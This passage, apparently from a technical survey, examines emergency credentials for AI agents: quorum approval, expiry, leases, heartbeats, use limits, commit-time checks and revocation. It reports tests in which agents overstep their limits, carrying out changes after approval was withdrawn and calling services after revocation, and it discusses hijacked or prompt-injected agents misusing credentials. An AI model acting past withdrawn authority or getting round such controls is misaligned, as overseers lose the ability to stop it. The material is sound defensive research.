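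He and Yu call the record a Justification Proof, although it is not a mathematical proof. It contains the proposed change, the condition of the system at the time, the applicable policies, a risk assessment and the limits of any credential issued. It leaves out the agent's reasoning, so the approvers judge the same recorded facts and an auditor can recheck them later.

The limits form a boundary with four parts,

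*B* = (*μ*, *ρ*, *τ*, *Ω*),

where *μ* is the permitted action, *ρ* the resource, *τ* the period and *Ω* the obligations. For the night agent, *μ* could be "restart", *ρ* one named database, *τ* two minutes, and *Ω* a duty to confirm just before the restart that the database is still unresponsive. The issuer can make the credential narrower than this boundary but never wider. It may shorten the period, for example, but cannot add a second database. If the cloud platform cannot enforce one of the limits, the issuer must place another component in between to do so, or refuse.

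The approvers are mostly programs. He and Yu's prototype has seven: two that check policy, two that check what depends on the resource, one that assesses risk, one that simulates the effects and one that brings in a person. Each approves, rejects or abstains. The quorum rule combines their answers using two thresholds, *k* for approvals and *r* for rejections:

- The framework rejects the request if any approver with a veto rejects it, or if at least *r* approvers do.
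- It approves the request if there is no veto, fewer than *r* approvers reject it and at least *k* approve it.
- In all other cases it escalates the request, for instance to a person.

With *k* = 4 and *r* = 2, a request with four approvals passes despite one rejection, unless that rejection is a veto, but two rejections block it. A request with three approvals and four abstentions is escalated. The prototype requires three approvals from at least two kinds of approver for low-risk changes, and four from at least three kinds for high-risk ones. For protected resources, the programs that check dependencies and the person also have a veto.

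In an emergency, a separate policy may change the quorum. The request still needs a Justification Proof, the credential must still be narrow, and the framework still records everything for later review. He and Yu give no emergency values for *k* and *r*. The lower an organization sets *k*, the more it depends on each approver, and at *k* = 1 a single faulty program could let a bad request through if nobody else objected. The framework itself collects information about current incidents when it builds the record, so an organization could make the lower quorum depend on that information rather than on the agent's claim that there is an emergency.

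He and Yu tested their prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests in a simulated cloud, including 2,000 for break-glass access. They compared it with ordinary standing permissions and with a policy check followed by standing permissions. They made 2,400 of the requests unsafe, for example by using outdated information or leaving out what depended on the resource.

| | Distributed Trust Framework | Policy check, then standing permissions | Standing permissions |
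|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests blocked or escalated | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Average resources exposed per approval | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Attempts to exceed the approved limits refused | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only one resource was exposed because the issuer creates each credential for one resource. The comparison does show how much an agent can reach under ordinary permissions. With a single approver, 61 of 200 malformed evaluations would have led to approval, while the full quorum stopped all 200. He and Yu chose the unsafe requests themselves, so a perfect score means the prototype caught the kinds of mistake they built it to catch.

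He and Yu report that the framework successfully processed all 2,000 break-glass requests and limited each to its exact target. They do not report how many requests were unsafe or how often the emergency policy refused one. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a relaxed quorum can distinguish real emergencies from false ones.

The mean decision time was 58.3 milliseconds, and 99% of decisions took less than about 171 milliseconds. These times exclude human approval, which He and Yu left out of the comparison because it takes minutes. Decisions may also take longer in a live cloud. Issuing the credential took 12.4 milliseconds on average in the prototype, whereas *Sovereign Execution Broker*, by the same two researchers, reports a median of 46.7 milliseconds for obtaining a temporary credential from Amazon's service. Even if the decision were several times slower, it would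 take well under a second.

Emergency credentials in the prototype had a median lifetime of 120 seconds. Amazon's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, so the issuer has to enforce the shorter lifetimes with its own checks.

He and Yu assume in their guarantees that nobody has compromised the approvers, the issuer or the evidence store, and they say the framework would not survive the compromise of all three. Some smaller failures would also be serious. The quorum can outvote one faulty approver, but there is no vote over the issuer, so an attacker who controlled it could presumably create credentials without approval.

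The approvers can also all make the same mistake. If all seven read the same outdated list of databases, they may all approve restarting the wrong one, and seven approvals then give little more protection than one. He and Yu acknowledge this and do not claim that the framework corrects a bad policy.

### Whether an agent should hold emergency rights

*Sovereign Execution Broker* is stricter about emergencies. In normal operation, a separate service first assesses an agent's proposal and signs a certificate for one specific change. The gateway then makes eight checks, including whether the request matches the certificate, whether the certificate has been used before and whether the system has changed since the assessment. It creates a temporary credential and carries out the change only after the request passes these checks. In the paper's own tests, the gateway blocked all 1,000 cases of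 each of nine kinds of attack or fault, such as altered requests and reused certificates.

The paper keeps emergency credentials away from agents because they would let an agent bypass the gateway. According to its security argument, an agent cannot change a production system without a valid certificate, because the cloud platform refuses any change that does not come through the gateway. The platform would accept a change made directly with a break-glass credential, so if an agent held one, prompt injection would be enough to cause damage that no certificate covers.

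The credentials are reserved for people, but the paper counts local administrators among the parties who might misuse an override. The gateway's checks on emergency requests therefore matter for them too.

*Decentralized Granular Access Control* goes further and bars agents from even starting a procedure that requires several people's approval. Its stated reason is that an unpredictable system should never be able to authorize its own high-risk operations, however well it has performed before, but an agent that requests approval is not authorizing anything. A better reason for the ban is that an agent can make more requests than people can properly review. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that manages an advertising budget and turns one instruction into hundreds of operations within seconds. A person who had to approve each one would soon approve them without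 reading. An attacker who controlled an agent could deliberately bury one harmful request among many harmless ones.

One argument for letting an agent's request through is that if only people can use emergency access, the service stays down until an engineer wakes up, even when the repair is a routine restart. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than the procedure suggests, because a half-asleep engineer with customers complaining is likely to approve any plausible fix the agent proposes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that for fast agents, organizations should replace approval of each action with rules set in advance, which people can write and discuss when they are not under pressure.

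When approval is slow, the engineer may also be looking at a description of the system that is ten minutes old. The gateway in *Sovereign Execution Broker* therefore checks the system again before it acts. In a simulated workload with the strictest setting, it rejected 4.2% of requests because something had changed in the meantime. That share would probably be higher during an outage, when much is changing at once, and each rejected request would need a new assessment.

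The two positions are closer than they look. In the Distributed Trust Framework, the agent never has a general emergency credential. It can only propose a change, and the emergency policy affects how many approvers must agree. Most of the security argument for keeping credentials away from agents would hold under this arrangement, provided that the platform still refuses every change that bypasses the gateway. The positions still differ on whether programs alone may approve an agent's emergency request. The tests cannot settle this because neither paper measured how either choice affects the length of outages or the number of harmful changes.

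Povey's requirement of a compensating transaction is a reasonable basis for deciding which requests a program could approve and which should wait for a person. Programs could approve actions that the organization has listed in advance and knows how to reverse, such as adding a server or switching traffic to a backup, once an independent alarm confirms the emergency. A limit on the number of requests would keep an agent from trying until one succeeds. Deleting data or changing who has access should wait for a person, even if the service stays down longer. Restarting a database is harder to classify because it may interrupt work that nobody can recover, so the organization should decide in advance which databases an agent may restart.

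## How an emergency credential expires by itself

Once the night agent has restarted the database and moved on to other work, its emergency credential should stop working even if nobody remembers to withdraw it. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a 2026 survey by Delinea, in which 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to cut off an AI tool's access at the end of a session. Some organizations left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. Delinea sells access-control software, and the article does not give the number of respondents.

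### What the service checks

An emergency credential expires when the service that receives it starts to refuse it, which happens once its end time has passed. The issuer writes an issue time and an end time into the credential and signs both, so the agent cannot alter them. On each request, the service verifies the signature and compares the end time with its own clock. It doesn't have to contact the issuer, so the credential expires even if the issuer is down.

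The service's clock may be wrong. If it runs 30 seconds behind the issuer's clock, the service accepts the credential for 30 seconds too long. Some services also accept credentials slightly past the end time on purpose, so that a small clock error doesn't lock out legitimate users. Let *T* be the lifetime, and let *s* be an allowance that covers both the clock error and any deliberate tolerance. The service then accepts the credential for at most

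*T* + *s*.

If each clock is within *ε* of the correct time, two clocks can differ by as much as 2*ε*, so *s* must be at least 2*ε*.

An agent that makes *v* calls a second can make up to *v*(*T* + *s*) calls before its credential expires, where *T* is the credential's lifetime in seconds and *s* is the allowance for clock error. At five calls a second with perfect clocks, the limit is 4,500 calls for a 15-minute credential and 600 for a two-minute one. A 30-second allowance adds 150 calls to each, which is about 3% more for the longer credential but 25% more for the shorter one, so very short lifetimes need accurate clocks.

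Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, treats an agent's speed as a security risk in itself. A person making one request a second can misuse a withdrawn credential 60 times in the last minute before it expires, while an agent making 100 requests a second can misuse it 6,000 times. Parakhin, who works for the identity-management company Okta, concludes that agents faster than about ten operations a second should not hold credentials whose only limit is an expiry time.

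### Limits shorter than the platform allows

The emergency credentials in He and Yu's prototype typically last two minutes, or five for destructive actions such as shutting down a server. Amazon's minimum is 15 minutes, so Amazon would keep accepting a two-minute credential for 13 minutes after its limit. The broker, the component that issues the credentials, therefore also has to act as a gateway. It checks the time before forwarding each call and refuses calls that arrive after the credential's limit.

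This works only if every call has to go through the broker. An agent with its own copy of the Amazon credential could call Amazon directly, and at five calls a second it could make 4,500 calls instead of 600. The broker refused every late request in He and Yu's tests, but those requests went through the broker, so the tests don't cover a copied credential. Amazon's policy language can also make a permission depend on the current time, so an issuer could have Amazon enforce the shorter limit, but the paper mentions only the session length and the broker's checks.

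### Leases

Whoever sets a fixed lifetime for a credential has to guess how long the emergency will last. Other designs let access continue as long as someone renews it, or limit how often the agent can use it. These designs differ in who can prolong access and in what happens when the issuer, or the agent that delegated the work, becomes unreachable.

| | What ends the access | Who can prolong it | If the issuer or parent agent is unreachable |
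|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | The end time | Nobody, without a new credential | Access continues until the end time |
| Lease | A missed renewal | The issuer, at the holder's request | Access continues until the current period ends |
| Heartbeat | The parent agent stops sending signed messages | Whoever controls the parent's signing key | Access ends once the last message is too old |
| Count | The agent has used all its permitted calls | The issuer | The remaining calls work if the service can count them itself |

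Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent across a network. With a lease on access rights, the issuer grants access for a short period, and the holder asks for another before it ends. An agent that crashes stops asking, so its access ends with the current period, without any cleanup. If a repair might take an hour, the issuer can grant access two minutes at a time, and an agent that finishes after five minutes never receives the rest of the hour. The issuer should not renew merely because the agent asks, since an agent misled by an attacker will also ask.

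### Heartbeats for groups of agents

When an agent divides a repair among sub-agents, they may keep working after it stops. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant with 50 sub-agents, each holding a token that lasts an hour. The assistant starts producing flawed code and the operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep changing and deploying software until their tokens expire.

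In Deochake's design, the parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, at a regular interval *h*. A sub-agent has to include a recent heartbeat in every authentication, together with a signature from its own key. The service checks both signatures and the age of the heartbeat, using only its clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. When the parent stops, there are no new heartbeats and the last one soon becomes too old. If *W* is the maximum age and *ε* the clock error, the sub-agents can continue for at most

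*W* + *h* + *ε*

after the parent stops. The extra *h* is there because a heartbeat carries the number of its interval instead of an exact time. With a ten-second interval and a maximum age of 30 seconds, the service accepts a heartbeat during its own interval and the next three, or up to 40 seconds in all. At five calls a second, that allows 200 calls for each sub-agent and 10,000 for all 50.

Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings. In another test, with three levels of agents and a limit of eight seconds, the refusal came at 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass, and the excess may only reflect how often the test sent requests. In a trial with GPT-4o-mini, an older model, five worker agents made 48 more calls in the 11.9 seconds after their orchestrator stopped, and none after that. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for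 most of the hour. Deochake also claims a 90-fold improvement over one-hour tokens, but the improvement from a two-minute credential to 40 seconds is threefold.

The service cannot distinguish a stopped parent from heartbeats lost in the network, so it refuses the sub-agents in both cases. In a simulation of 100 sub-agents, losing 10% of heartbeats caused the service to refuse 0.15% of legitimate requests. The simulation treated the losses as independent, but a network failure during an emergency would probably block many heartbeats in a row. Having the parent send heartbeats in advance reduced the wrongful refusals to 0.01%, but the sub-agents could then also use those heartbeats after the parent had stopped.

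A service whose clock was 30 seconds behind accepted sub-agents for 70 seconds instead of 40. A service whose clock is ahead can refuse heartbeats that are still fresh.

Heartbeats from a parent agent are a poor basis for emergency access because they show only that the parent is running, not that it is behaving well or that the emergency continues. Deochake relies on separate monitoring to detect a misbehaving parent and shut it down. The issuer could instead send the heartbeats, and only while an independent alarm is active.

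The published check also covers only the immediate parent's heartbeat. If the agent at the top of a larger group stops, something must make the agents in the middle stop their own heartbeats too. Services that haven't added the check are another risk, because they would accept the token for its full nominal lifetime. Deochake suggests setting that lifetime to, for example, 24 hours, since the heartbeats determine when the token actually ends.

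### Credentials that run out after a number of uses

Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after *n* operations, when the agent has to return to the issuer. This limits the number of calls no matter how fast the agent makes them. If the issuer withdraws permission before the credential expires, the agent can make only its remaining calls, at most *n*.

In Parakhin's simulation, an agent making 100 calls per time step made 6,000 unauthorized calls when its credential lasted 60 steps and 50 when its credential was limited to 50 calls. These results match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent works at a constant speed, so they mostly confirm the arithmetic. In another scenario, with slower agents that delegated work to one another, call limits had no advantage. The agents averaged 32.3 unauthorized calls with call-limited credentials and 29.9 with time-limited ones, partly because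 the time-limited credentials had only 20 steps left when the issuer withdrew permission.

Allowing fewer operations per credential means more renewals. With a limit of 50 operations, the agent must renew for 2% of its operations, and with a limit of ten, for 10%. A low limit can still permit great harm, since one call may be enough to delete a database. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could save its remaining calls for the most damaging operations.

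The usage counter must be outside the agent, because a hijacked agent could ignore its own counter. It must also account for copies of the agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that may spend 100 units and splits into two successors. If each successor inherits the whole budget, together they can spend 200. Their solution is a shared ledger that divides the unspent budget between the successors and retires the original agent in the same step.

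Bowers, Bauer and colleagues developed the idea of single-use credentials in *Consumable Credentials in Linear-Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (2007), where using a credential once makes it unavailable everywhere. But an issuer can undermine this limit by handing out replacements. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) examine agents that crash, retry or change their plans and then request a new token for an action they have already carried out. The new token has a new identifier, so a service that only checks for reused tokens accepts it. In their tests, designs that kept a lasting record of the approved action and its remaining uses prevented this. For the night agent, the issuer would have to record both which token the agent used and that it has used its one restart for this incident.

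Counts work best together with a time limit. Without one, a thief could use a forgotten credential years later. With both limits, the agent can make at most

min(*n*, *v*(*T* + *s*))

calls. The night agent might receive permission for one restart within two minutes.

### When the approval changes before the action

A credential can remain valid after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the night agent gets its approval at 02:14 and an engineer repairs the database by hand at 02:15. The two-minute credential still works, but a restart would now interrupt a healthy database. In the design by He and Yu, the broker checks such conditions immediately before the call, which leaves a short gap between the check and the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which closes the gap by making the two a single indivisible step.

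When the service makes a change, it must have a complete justification for that exact change. The approval must still be valid, the facts behind it must still be true, and any required earlier steps must be finished. The request must match what someone approved, and the agent must be using a permitted route.

All these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second person approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. A service might ask separately whether any approval is still valid and whether any approval names the current version. Both answers would be yes, although nobody's valid approval covers version 8. If *J* stands for a justification and *c* for a condition, the service should require

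∃*J* ∀*c*: *J* satisfies *c*,

whereas the separate questions establish only

∀*c* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies *c*.

Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mix-up only in constructed cases, but the paper also lists 17 published flaws in three deployed agent products that involved other mismatches between approvals and actions. All have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in the same product, so the list is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

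The paper also tested whether agents notice such changes. Five models worked on 18 synthetic tasks, with instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions held. During each task, the approval or one of its conditions changed. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agents completed the task with an unauthorized change.

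| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider refused some requests. The results without a signal partly reflect changes the agents could not discover. But their ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of those tasks without authorization. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. Even a careful agent can miss a withdrawal that comes after its last check, so the service has to check as well.

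In a separate set of coding tasks, three of the models published code to a production system in all 12 runs where someone had withdrawn the approval and the service checked only the file version. The code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval, it refused all 12 attempts. In 11 of these runs, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed.

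A single indivisible step is harder to arrange when one service stores the approval and another makes the change. The approval service can instead issue a single-use reservation for the exact change, which the other service uses up as it makes the change. If the reservation lasts *τ* and each clock is within *ε* of a common time, the change happens at most *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issues the reservation. Withdrawing the approval during that time doesn't cancel the reservation, so *τ* should be short.

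A reservation can also expire too soon to be used. Santos-Grueiro ran 16 requests at once from a single program on a desktop computer, where the median delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. Almost no requests succeeded with reservations of 100 milliseconds, while about 99% succeeded with one second. On cloud machines, with a separate process for each request, the delay was about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% succeeded within 100 milliseconds. When all 16 requests concerned the same record, only one succeeded, even with a ten-second reservation, because the first change made the version named in the others out of date.

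### When the emergency outlasts the credential

The Facebook outage of 2021 lasted about six hours. An agent working on it throughout would need 180 two-minute credentials in a row, or 24 that last 15 minutes. Suppose each renewal has a 99.9% chance of success, independently of the others, and the agent cannot retry. It would have about an 84% chance of keeping its access for the whole six hours with two-minute credentials, and about 98% with 15-minute ones. Renewals are probably less reliable during a real outage.

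Renewing early gives the agent time to retry, but it increases the load on the issuer. A thousand agents with two-minute credentials send about eight requests a second if they renew at the last moment, and about 17 if they renew halfway through. Software can easily make these decisions, but a person who had to approve 180 renewals for a single agent would soon stop reading them.

An agent that loses access halfway through a repair can leave the system worse than before. For example, it might move users to a backup server and then be unable to move them back. To reduce this risk, the gateway can check before such a step that enough time remains to finish or reverse it. If not, the agent should renew its credential first. The issuer could also grant a separate, longer-lasting permission that only lets the agent undo what it has done.

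The simplest way to avoid these interruptions is to renew the credential automatically, but if the agent only has to ask for renewal, a hijacked agent can keep its access indefinitely. The short lifetime would then stop only a thief who had copied the credential and could not renew it.

An issuer can avoid this by limiting the whole grant as well as each credential. It might issue two-minute credentials under a one-hour grant, renew them only while an independent alarm is active, and never set an end time beyond the hour. Once the alarm cleared, access would end within *T* + *s* of the last renewal. If the alarm stayed on by mistake, access would still end within *s* of the end of the hour. A six-hour outage would require six human decisions instead of 180. People would also need a way to extend access by hand, because the outage might disable the alarm too.

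## How access is revoked early and work already started is stopped

Suppose the night agent has a 15-minute credential that expires at 02:29. At 02:17 an engineer notices that the agent is copying customer records instead of restarting the database. If she waits for the credential to expire, the agent can continue for another 12 minutes. She can revoke the credential instead, but the database will accept it until the database receives the revocation, and commands the agent has already sent may still run after that.

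### Ways to withdraw a credential

The main revocation methods differ in who checks the credential, how quickly they take effect, and what happens if the service that holds the credential's current status is unreachable.

| Method | Who checks | When it takes effect | If the status service is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of revoked credentials | The receiving service, using its own copy | At the next download | The service keeps using an old list |
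| Query at each use | The issuer, when the receiving service asks | At the agent's next call | The service must refuse every call or accept it unchecked |
| Pushed signal | The receiving service, using the notices it has received | When the notice arrives | The service keeps accepting the credential |
| Cutoff time | The receiving service, using the issue time in the credential | When the new cutoff arrives | The service keeps using the old cutoff |
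| Destroying the agent's key | The receiving service, when it asks for proof of the key | At the agent's next call | The method still works |

If the database downloads a revocation list every five minutes, it may accept a revoked credential for almost that long. The issuer can remove a credential from the list once it expires, so short credential lifetimes keep the list small.

In OAuth, a widely used standard for letting software act on a user's behalf, a service can query whether a credential is still valid each time it is used, which is called introspection. Revocation then takes effect quickly, but every call needs an extra network request. A thousand agents making five calls a second would cause 5,000 queries a second, compared with about eight renewals a second for two-minute credentials. A service can reduce the load by storing each answer for a minute, but a revoked credential may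 then work for up to a minute longer.

With pushed signals, the issuer sends services a notice when something changes. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework standardizes these notices between organizations. Services then don't have to query the issuer constantly, but a service that receives no notices cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the connection has failed. Regular test messages would reveal a broken connection.

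A cutoff time makes services refuse every credential issued before, say, 02:17. This helps when nobody knows which credentials a thief has copied. It also interrupts every legitimate agent with an older credential, and all of them will ask the issuer for a new one at once. It doesn't help if the thief has the issuer's signing key, because the thief can forge credentials with a later issue time.

If a token works only with a secret key held by the agent, destroying that key makes the token useless, provided nobody has copied the key. Destroying the issuer's signing key only prevents the issuer from signing new tokens with it, because services can still verify existing tokens with the matching public key. To revoke those tokens, services must also stop trusting that public key, which invalidates every token signed with the destroyed key.

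None of these methods affects a service that checks permission only at login and then leaves the session open. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking authorization at every tool call.

### Why offline checks delay revocation

A service that checks a credential offline uses only the credential and information it already has. Revoking the agent's credential doesn't change the credential itself, so the service can't detect the revocation unless it receives new information.

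Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) write in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* that revocation is very hard or impossible without a status service, but that using one makes every transaction take longer. They consider the delay acceptable in most cases because networks are available almost everywhere. That reasoning is weaker for emergency access, because the emergency may involve a network failure.

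The trade-off becomes harder when agents delegate. In Subramanian and Sengupta's example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000, and Atlas gives a flight-booking agent permission to reserve tickets worth up to $1,500. The user can stop both agents by revoking Atlas's permission, but an airline that checks only the booking agent's token will not notice, because that token has not itself been revoked. The airline must follow the chain back to the user and check that each permission is still valid, which may require several queries.

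If the status service is down, refusing every call also stops the legitimate repair, but accepting calls unchecked lets a thief keep using a stolen credential by blocking access to the service. The choice matters less if the credential expires in two minutes than if it never expires.

### The precedent of web certificates

Web browsers have faced the same problem since the 1990s. A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, but browsers still have to find out that it was revoked.

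Revocation lists grew too long for browsers to download conveniently. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let a browser check a single certificate, but this slowed down connections and revealed to the authority which site the person was visiting. If no answer came, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because otherwise a failure at the authority would have made many websites unreachable. An attacker who could intercept the connection to a website could often block the query too, and so get a revoked certificate accepted.

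Browser makers now compile revocation data and send it to browsers in advance. Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will cut it to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, shut down its OCSP service in 2025 and offers certificates that last about six days. Certificates that short do not need to carry revocation information under the forum's rules.

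In 2026, short lifetimes have replaced revocation only for a small class of web certificates, such as those that last six days. A 200-day certificate still needs revocation. Emergency credentials that last two minutes are much closer to the six-day certificates in this respect, but they depend far more on the issuer. A website that renews its six-day certificate three days early can keep working if the issuer is unavailable for a day, whereas an agent with a two-minute credential loses access during a five-minute outage.

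### How long a stolen credential keeps working

The exposure window of a stolen credential depends on four quantities, all measured in seconds:

- *r* is the credential's remaining life at the moment of the theft.
- *s* is the allowance for clock error.
- *d* is the delay until someone, or some program, detects the theft and revokes the credential.
- *p* is the delay until every service enforces the revocation.

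Expiry stops the thief after at most *r* + *s* and revocation after *d* + *p*. The credential therefore works for at most

min(*r* + *s*, *d* + *p*).

*d* is usually the hardest to estimate. *Optional Traps* (2026) measured something close to it by planting a decoy credential that no legitimate user needed. When an agent playing an attacker used the decoy, the gateway immediately revoked that agent's access. It caught three agents this way, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the decoy, and denied their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. A stolen genuine credential doesn't raise an alarm on its first use, so detection would probably take longer.

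The table uses *d* = 59 seconds for a decoy and *d* = 300 seconds for an alarm program that runs every five minutes and revokes the credential automatically. It also uses *p* = 5 and *s* = 30, and its figures are for a thief who steals the credential just after the issuer creates it and makes five calls a second.

| Credential and circumstances | *r* + *s* | *d* + *p* | Longest use | Most calls |
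|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, decoy | 930 s | 64 s | 64 s | 320 |
| 15 minutes, five-minute alarm | 930 s | 305 s | 305 s | 1,525 |
| 15 minutes, revocation service down | 930 s | No limit | 930 s | 4,650 |
| 2 minutes, five-minute alarm | 150 s | 305 s | 150 s | 750 |
| 2 minutes, revocation service down | 150 s | No limit | 150 s | 750 |

The two-minute credential expires before the five-minute alarm, so losing the revocation service does not lengthen its exposure window. For the 15-minute credential, the same loss triples the window. A permanent credential never expires, so the thief can use it until someone restores the service.

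Automatic revocation shortens *d*, but it can also cut off a legitimate agent. In another *Optional Traps* experiment, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened a debugging page, chose the decoy it found there over that key, and lost its access. During an emergency, such a mistake could remove the only agent working on the repair.

The formula assumes that the thief cannot renew the credential or use it to create another one. It also covers only new requests, not work that a service accepted before the revocation.

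### When a revocation is complete

An issuer might report success as soon as another system acknowledges its revocation notice. But *p* ends only when the last gateway refuses the credential. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

- C0: The issuer records the revocation.
- C1: The sending system queues a signed notice.
- C2: The receiving system acknowledges it.
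- C3: The receiving system verifies and stores it.
- C4: Every gateway starts refusing the credential and confirms this.
- C5: No forbidden change gets through any gateway during a set observation period.

For a delegated permission *e* and an observation period *W*, the revocation is complete when

C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g*, C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

all hold. The stages in between are signs of progress, but they can be identical in two very different situations. In one, every gateway refuses the credential. In the other, the receiving system has stored the notice but failed to pass it to one gateway, which still accepts calls. A monitor that sees only the first four stages cannot tell these apart.

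Liu and colleagues reproduced the failure on 16 cloud machines, using eight gateways and two receiving systems, each serving four gateways. They revoked access through Keycloak, an open-source login server, and then sent 225 calls that should all have failed. With normal delivery, the gateways refused every call. They then blocked the connections from one receiving system to its four gateways. That system still acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, but 112 of the 225 calls went through and changed a file or database row. The same happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines.

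The 112 calls were those assigned to the four gateways that were cut off, so the roughly 50% failure rate reflects the design of the test. It doesn't show how often such failures happen in practice.

In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues revoked access while an agent using GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, was working on file and database tasks. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, all of which failed. When one path failed to deliver the revocation, the agent made 344 calls and 145 changes. Refusals probably led the agent to give up, so a gateway that misses a revocation may also receive more calls than one that enforces it.

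Polling, where the receiving system asks for new notices, did not automatically repair a failed push. Keycloak treated an acknowledged notice as delivered and stopped offering it. One solution is to keep the notice pending until every gateway confirms that it has enforced the revocation. The researchers also simulated a system with 1,000 gateways that used a separate repair path to recover missed notices. When an operator suppressed 20% of deliveries, each gateway admitted an average of 0.9 calls after revocation, compared with 50.5 when gateways polled a log. At 50% suppression, the average with the repair path was still only 1.7 calls, but the system exceeded the message limit the researchers had set in advance.

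Confirmation from every gateway is not enough if the credential worked somewhere else. The final verdict covers only the gateways and calls on the monitor's list, during the chosen period. A credential that expires will also stop working at an unlisted gateway, if that gateway checks the expiry time.

### Which agents lose access

Revoking an agent's authority can affect the agents it has delegated work to. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent each authorize the same specialist agent, which then authorizes a helper. If the scheduling agent withdraws its permission, the specialist should normally keep working for the billing agent. A system that revokes everything below the withdrawn permission would stop both the specialist and its helper.

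Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, calculate the correct result from a graph in which each arrow is one delegation. Let reach(*G*) be the agents that some chain of valid delegations in graph *G* connects to an original source of authority. If someone withdraws the delegation *e*, the agents that should lose access are

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

meaning those that had a valid chain before the withdrawal and have none after it. In the example, *T* is empty. If the billing agent later withdraws its permission too, *T* contains the specialist and the helper.

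If both permissions are withdrawn at the same moment, a program that checks each withdrawal separately would find that the other permission still supports the specialist, and would revoke nobody's access. The program has to remove both permissions before it recalculates who still has access.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Thirteen had an agent with more than one source of authority. VERA preserved access in all 320 cases where a top-down revocation would have wrongly removed it from such an agent. Eight combinations involved an agent shared across organizations. An organization that revokes only the agents in its own records can miss one that belongs to another organization.

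This calculation is right when any one source of authority is enough. It is wrong if the specialist needed approval from both agents, because losing either should then stop it. It is also wrong if someone has hijacked the specialist itself, because every permission it holds must then be revoked. VERA only works out who should lose access, and getting the revocation to the services is a separate problem.

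### Why a revoked identity should stay on record

Deleting the agent's account after an incident removes access, but it can also remove the information needed to explain what happened and to prevent the access from coming back.

If the audit log identifies the agent only by an account number, a reviewer needs the account record to learn which agent it was, who ran it and what rights it had. Deleting the account can also free the agent's name for reuse. A new agent with the same name might then inherit permissions that someone forgot to remove, and a reviewer might attribute the old agent's actions to the new one.

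Revoking access is harder for agents than for people because agents are easy to copy and restore. An administrator might restore last week's backup of a revoked agent, with an old credential still in its files. Zhu and Wang's design for self-modifying agents treats the restored agent as a new one, even if its code is identical. It gets a new identity and must obtain new authority, while the ledger keeps the old identity, marked as closed, and the budget it spent.

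The ledger also needs that record to stop the agent's descendants. A sub-agent might be offline when someone revokes its parent, then return a day later with a permission that looks valid. The gateway has to trace that permission to the revoked parent, which requires the parent's record. In Zhu and Wang's own tests, the design gave the expected answer in all 32 constructed cases, but those cases assume that every action passes through the gateway.

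An organization should disable the account, remove its permissions and permanently retire its identifier. It can still delete personal data it has no reason to keep. It should also preserve the list of revocations, because restoring the issuer's database from an old backup could make revoked credentials valid again.

### Cancelled tasks that keep running

Stopping an agent's task can fail even on a single computer. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks using small programs with no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. In each cancellation test, a task started an action, the program cancelled the task, and Khan checked whether the action still took effect after the framework reported the cancellation.

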